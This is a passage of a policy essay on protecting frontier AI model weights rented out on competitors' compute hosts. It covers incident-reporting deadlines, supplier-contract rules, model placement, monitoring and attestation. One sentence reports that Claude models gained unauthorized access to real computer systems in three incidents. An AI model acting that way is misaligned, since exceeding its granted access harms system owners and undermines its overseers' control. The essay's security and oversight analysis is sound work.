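| When the time starts | When the lab discovers the incident | When the lab determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that it happened | When the lab becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a theft of weights |
| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
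| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), Anthropic wouldn't have to tell the state if someone stole Claude's weights for a rival, as long as nobody got hurt. The RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition. Both laws also count some harms above $1 billion, but only if the model itself did something such as carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. So the same theft of weights might be reportable if the model carried it out but not if a technician did.

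The EU code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, specifically mentions the theft of model weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, so in this scenario they would have to report first to the EU's AI Office. The fines also differ enormously. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue in about eight minutes.

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that New York opened a registration portal for developers in November and that a law similar to New York's starts in Illinois in 2027. The law firm DWT warned in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the federal government might try to strike down the California and New York laws.

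None of these rules requires a host to report a theft from a tenant. DWT notes that companies that only host other developers' models fall outside New York's law. SpaceX may be covered because it develops Grok, but it would have to report only incidents involving its own models. Any member of the public, including a SpaceX technician, can send a report to either state. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI developers, but only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of such incidents, which would leave out most technicians.

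A lab's contract may restrict what the lab can tell the authorities. OpenAI's confidentiality terms allow disclosures the law requires, but neither state would require a report if someone stole the weights and nobody was hurt. OpenAI might then need CoreWeave's consent to describe the host's security failures to either state. Meta's contract restricts the host more, since CoreWeave generally can't volunteer information to regulators without Meta's approval. A lab that wants the public to learn of a theft should negotiate an exception that covers both voluntary and required reports to any government agency.

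### How a late notice uses up the time

Suppose that at noon on a Monday in early 2027, SpaceX discovers that someone opened one of Anthropic's cabinets overnight without a repair order. At 3 p.m. the police tell Anthropic that a man who poisoned several people had used an unfiltered copy of Claude. Anthropic now has good reason to believe that someone stole the weights and that people were injured as a result, so its reporting deadlines start running under all three sets of rules. But only SpaceX knows about the cabinet. The table shows how much time Anthropic would have left when SpaceX told it about the cabinet, counting each day as 24 hours.

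| SpaceX tells Anthropic | Warning of imminent danger (24 hours) | New York (72 hours) | EU code (5 days) | California (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 4 p.m. (after 4 hours) | 23 hours | 71 hours | 119 hours | 359 hours |
| Tuesday, noon (after 24 hours) | 3 hours | 51 hours | 99 hours | 339 hours |
| Thursday, noon (after 72 hours) | Deadline passed 45 hours ago | 3 hours | 51 hours | 291 hours |

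If SpaceX had 72 hours to give notice, the limit OpenAI accepted for its notices to CoreWeave, Anthropic would have three hours to include the opened cabinet in its report to New York. Anthropic could still file on time. The reporting form under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use of the model was involved, and the lab may amend the report later. California's rules are almost identical. But Anthropic's first report would contain little about how the weights got out or whether the thief could take more.

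The delay would do more damage to the evidence. Colossus 1 might have about 300 interruptions in those three days, and any of the resulting repairs or restarts could destroy a trace of the theft.

Without the tip from the police, a late notice from SpaceX wouldn't shorten Anthropic's time to report, because Anthropic's deadlines would start only when it learned of the theft. But the public would wait longer. If SpaceX took 72 hours to tell Anthropic and Anthropic took the full 15 days to report, California might not hear of the incident until 18 days after SpaceX discovered it. A lab should therefore negotiate a notice period of a few hours, starting when the host first sees something suspicious.

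### What the EU requires of banks' suppliers

Banks have a similar problem, because they depend on technology companies whose buildings and records they don't control. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 30 says every contract these firms have with a technology supplier must require the supplier to help when an incident affects its service, either free or at a price agreed in advance, and to cooperate fully with the firm's regulators.

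If the technology supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set notice periods and give the firm, anyone it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They can also copy relevant documents on the supplier's premises. If this would affect other customers' rights, the firm and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance.

A similar rule for AI would give labs several things that the main text of OpenAI's contract lacks, including a right to enter the building and access for regulators. It would also strengthen a lab's bargaining position. If every frontier lab had to insist on the same terms, SpaceX couldn't avoid them by renting to another lab, though it could still keep the machines for Grok.

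The large cloud companies couldn't easily claim that such terms are unworkable, since they already accept them from banks. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors designated 19 technology suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This lets the supervisors inspect those companies directly. An AI rule would need to give regulators similar power over hosts, because Article 30 binds the bank, not the supplier. Computers are in such short supply that a host could refuse the terms and still fill its data center with other work.

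Copying Article 30 wouldn't be enough, because it was written mainly to deal with suppliers that fail or get hacked, not ones that might steal from their customers. It requires the contract to set notice periods but doesn't limit their length, and it doesn't stop a supplier from running the investigation when its staff are suspects. A version for AI should set that limit in hours, require the host to preserve physical evidence, and put a neutral investigator in charge when the host is under suspicion.

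SpaceX could fairly object that unrestricted access would let a competitor's engineers into the site where it trains Grok. To address this, the rule could reserve physical inspections for the regulator or an independent firm, which would tell the lab only what it found about the lab's own machines.

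## Choosing what to run on the host, and showing outsiders it is safe

If SpaceX won't let Anthropic's inspectors into Colossus, Anthropic can still limit what it could lose there by choosing which models run at the site, since nobody can steal weights that were never stored there. But a lab that keeps its best models off a host's computers needs enough machines elsewhere, and it will struggle to prove to outsiders that it has kept those models away.

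### Ways to divide the work

| Measure | Benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest weights and all training on better-protected machines | The less trusted host never holds the most valuable files | Waiting for those machines, or doing less work |
| Run only older or smaller models on the less trusted host | A theft there does less damage | Less revenue from each machine |
| Keep keys and monitoring elsewhere | The host can't switch off the monitors or hide key releases | Space on the better-protected machines |
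| Hold spare capacity with a second host | A cutoff does less damage | Rent for machines that do less urgent work |

Better-protected machines may not cost Anthropic more, because it already pays a premium for short-term capacity. Its computing costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million over the same period, though $2.0 billion of donation-matching charges also contributed. If SpaceX supplied the short-term capacity, Anthropic paid extra for the host it had most reason to distrust.

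It did so because the alternatives weren't ready. Forlini reports that Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years for Anthropic Direct's dedicated buildings. Until those buildings open, keeping sensitive work off SpaceX's machines means giving that work a bigger share of the machines at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies are also competitors, and Anthropic warned its investors that they may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs.

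Running older models on the less trusted host works only if that host supplies a small part of the lab's capacity. In May, Anthropic listed agreements for up to 5 gigawatts with Amazon and 5 gigawatts with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. If Anthropic took the 10 gigawatts that Musk has mentioned, SpaceX would supply as much as those two agreements combined. Musk expects SpaceX to have at least 13 gigawatts running by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times UK. Customer demand for Anthropic's older models probably wouldn't fill 10 gigawatts.

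A model small enough to fit on a single server has a technical advantage because it doesn't have to send its calculations across the host's network. But a small or old model can be dangerous if stolen. If a model needed ASL-3 protection last year because it could help someone build a biological weapon, a thief could still use it for that today.

Keys are easy to keep elsewhere, since a server needs one only when it loads a model. A monitor that reads text can also be far away, because text takes up little space and a signal takes only about 15 milliseconds to travel 1,500 kilometers through optical fiber and back.

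A monitor that examines the model's internal activity, as OpenAI's does, is much harder to move. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. A server producing 10,000 tokens a second would then generate 20 gigabytes of this data a second, 400,000 times as much as the text. Sending it out would also defeat any limit on outgoing data meant to protect the weights. The lab therefore has to run this monitor beside the model and send out only the results. Because the host could tamper with a monitor on its own machines, the lab should also check the text elsewhere. If the text monitors needed the full 20 percent that OpenAI estimates for its system, every 100 machines at the less trusted host would require 20 at a more trusted one.

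Spare capacity costs the most. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, when the contract was worth $1.25 billion a month. If the cost of moving grew in proportion to the rent, it would now be about $7 billion to $12 billion. Keeping enough spare machines to replace everything at SpaceX makes little sense, because it would cost about $37 billion a year at the same prices. A reserve of one-tenth would cost $3.7 billion a year and could keep the monitors running and serve the most important customers. The lab could use those machines for research it can interrupt, so an emergency would mainly delay experiments.

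### What Anthropic runs at Colossus

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* (May 2026) said that Colossus 1 would "directly improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers", which means inference. But *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), by the host, SpaceXAI, describes Colossus 1 as a computer for training and fine-tuning as well as inference.

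Its mixture of H100s, H200s and GB200s makes it better suited to inference, as Tom's Hardware reported. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, so the faster chips must wait for the slower ones. In inference, separate groups of chips process customers' requests, and each group can run at its own speed.

Musk wrote that he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because SpaceX's AI business "had already moved training to Colossus 2", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. But Anthropic now also rents at Colossus 2. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data centers, lists three users of Colossus 2: Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business, and Cursor, a coding tool company that SpaceX agreed to buy. The other two compete with Anthropic.

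Anthropic has an alternative of similar size at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns the data center and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts in November and Colossus 2 at about 946. A single-tenant site is a better place for new weights because no other tenant's engineers have a reason to be near the machines, though Amazon's staff still do.

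SpaceX's revenue suggests that Anthropic has used SpaceX's machines for more than serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing for paying customers and took in about $16.3 billion, or about 15 cents of computing per dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving paying customers in the third quarter would have cost $2.5 billion. If Anthropic is SpaceX's "Customer B", it paid SpaceX twice that, $5.0 billion, in the same quarter. The high price of short-term capacity and the computing used by Claude's free users could each explain part of the difference. But Anthropic also runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's chips, so it was probably using some of SpaceX's for research.

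Reinforcement learning would suit Colossus 1 because much of the work is inference, in which a model makes separate attempts at tasks. But it would be riskier than serving customers because it would put copies of an unreleased model on the host's machines.

None of these sources identifies the models at either site. Anthropic's announcement describes no protections specific to Colossus, and the passage Willison quoted from SpaceX's filing covers only capacity, price and exit terms. Anthropic's August Risk Report warns about less mature providers, and that warning could well apply to a site that SpaceX built in a hurry. A customer reading these documents couldn't tell whether Anthropic uses confidential computing there or has its own inspectors in the building.

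### Three models and two hosts

Suppose a lab has an old model that adds little to what people can find online, a current model that could help someone build a weapon if its filters were removed, and an unreleased model that can also break into well-defended networks. Host A offers a dedicated building and lets the lab's inspectors in. Host B is a rival that refuses inspections.

The numbers below are invented. They are based on an assumed yearly chance that someone steals a given model's weights, which is 0.5 percent at A and 3 percent at B. The loss from a theft includes harm to the public.

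| Model | Machines needed | Loss from a theft | Average yearly loss at A | Average yearly loss at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30,000 | $0.5 billion | $2.5 million | $15 million |
| Current | 60,000 | $20 billion | $100 million | $600 million |
| Unreleased | 30,000 | $200 billion | $1 billion | $6 billion |

The lab rents 60,000 machines from A and 90,000 from B. It should place the unreleased model first, because running it at A instead of B saves an average of $5 billion a year. That leaves 30,000 machines at A, half of what the current model needs.

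A thief needs only one copy of the current model, so running half of its copies at A would expose it to theft at both sites. The yearly chance of theft would be about 3.5 percent and the average loss $700 million, compared with $600 million if the lab ran all the copies at B. The lab should therefore put the current model and the old one at B and use its remaining machines at A for research it can interrupt. If B cut the lab off, those machines could serve half of the current model's customers.

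The lab could also keep the current model away from B altogether and serve only half of its customers, from A. This would be worthwhile if

(*p*_B − *p*_A) × *L* > *V*

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the yearly chances of theft at each host, *L* is the loss from a theft, and *V* is what the lab would have earned from the customers it turns away. If those customers are worth $3 billion a year, *L* would have to exceed $120 billion. The current model's $20 billion is well below that, so the lab should run it at B.

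The answer changes if the current and unreleased models have the same weights and different filters, like Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stealing the current model would then cause the $200 billion loss, and the lab should keep it off B's machines even though this means turning customers away. So a lab deciding where to run a model has to judge what the weights could do without the filters.

The result also depends on the chance of theft at B, which nobody knows. If it were 1 percent instead of 3, *L* would have to exceed $600 billion, and the lab could run even the shared weights there. The lab's managers would be tempted to choose the lower estimate because it lets them serve more customers. Inspections would provide some evidence for that estimate, so B's refusal to allow them is a reason to assume the higher one.

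The formula also treats a broken promise as a cost that revenue can offset. If a lab has promised to resist corporate spies, revenue doesn't justify a placement that fails to do so. The lab should first rule out any placement that would break its commitments, then compare the costs of the rest.

### What outsiders can check

Customers and regulators see only Claude's answers, which look the same wherever Claude runs, so they have to rely on other evidence that the lab has chosen its hosts sensibly and that the hosts behave properly.

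| Evidence | What it can reveal about a careless host | What it can reveal about a host acting in bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit | Missing rules and skipped checks | Little, because the host supplies the records |
| External review under Anthropic's policy | Whether Anthropic checked on the host | Whatever Anthropic found, or that the host refused to answer |
| Published software measurements | Outdated or incorrect software | Altered software, but not an interposer or a well-forged report |
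| Penalties for false statements | Nothing directly | Nothing, unless someone else uncovers the deception |

For a SOC 2 report, a company describes its own systems and security controls, and an accounting firm examines them. In the more demanding version, the auditors also test whether the controls worked over several months. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has an organized way of managing security risks. Under both standards, the company largely decides which parts of its business the audit covers. A lab's SOC 2 report can leave out its hosts' controls entirely, so a customer would need to check whether Anthropic's report covers Colossus before relying on it.

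These audits are good at finding carelessness, such as former employees whose badges still open doors, but much worse at finding a single theft. Colossus 1 might have about 36,500 interruptions a year. If one of them were a cover for installing an interposer, an auditor who checked the paperwork for 40 would have about a 0.1 percent chance of picking that one, and its paperwork might look normal. If staff skipped the two-person rule in 1 percent of all repairs, the auditor would have a 33 percent chance of seeing at least one case. NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro was more relevant to a lab than either standard, because it examined whether administrators had any way to reach customers' data.

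The yearly external review under Anthropic's policy covers only Anthropic's own procedures, so it gives the reviewer no right to enter Colossus or question SpaceX's technicians. The reviewer could still ask whether Anthropic had requested a list of everyone who can open its cabinets, and whether SpaceX had supplied one. If SpaceX had refused, that would be worth publishing, but if it had supplied a false list, Anthropic and the reviewer would probably both accept it.

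Outsiders sometimes get a closer look. After reporting in July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, Anthropic planned to work with METR on an independent review. Such reviewers, or the embedded evaluators that Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept, could see which models Anthropic sends to which host, and might object if it sent an unreleased one to Colossus II. But they would need SpaceX's help to find out what SpaceX's staff had done.

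Apple lets outsiders check its Private Cloud Compute service without asking anyone's permission. It publishes a digest of every version of the software that its servers run for users, in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. An iPhone encrypts each question so that only a server whose attestation report matches a digest in the log can read it. Apple also publishes the software, so researchers can look for hidden ways to copy users' data.

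Anthropic could do the same for the software that runs Claude on rented machines. If SpaceX then installed a program that copied answers, the server's digest would no longer match and customers' devices would refuse to connect. No other evidence in the table would expose the change so quickly. The main drawback for Anthropic would be losing secrecy, because researchers can't judge a digest without seeing the code behind it. It could show the code to a few chosen reviewers and publish only the digests, though outsiders would then have to trust the reviewers.

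Published measurements have the same weaknesses as attestation, so they wouldn't reveal an interposer or a report forged with a stolen key. Apple designs its own chips and servers, and it inspects the components before sealing each server. Anthropic would need similar control over the machines at Colossus before customers could rely on its measurements as much as on Apple's.

California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they follow their own safety frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine, which is up to $1 million. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. If SpaceX hid a theft of Claude's weights and Anthropic then assured the public that they were safe, this exemption would probably cover Anthropic. SpaceX might not have violated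 this part of the law either, because its own framework covers Grok, not Claude.

Securities law allows much larger claims. Investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them, and the damages depend on how much they lost on the shares. This applies to both SpaceX and Anthropic. But investors generally can't demand internal documents until a judge decides that their complaint is strong enough to proceed, so they would need some evidence of a hidden theft before they could force SpaceX to hand over more.

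Such laws work best when a company has made a statement precise enough to disprove. In its May announcement, Anthropic wrote that it would expand abroad only where its supply chain, including facilities, "will be secure". A prosecutor would struggle to prove that false. Anthropic could instead state that it never loads an unreleased model onto machines at a site where a competitor trains its own models. A single deployment record, or one employee willing to talk, would be enough to disprove this.
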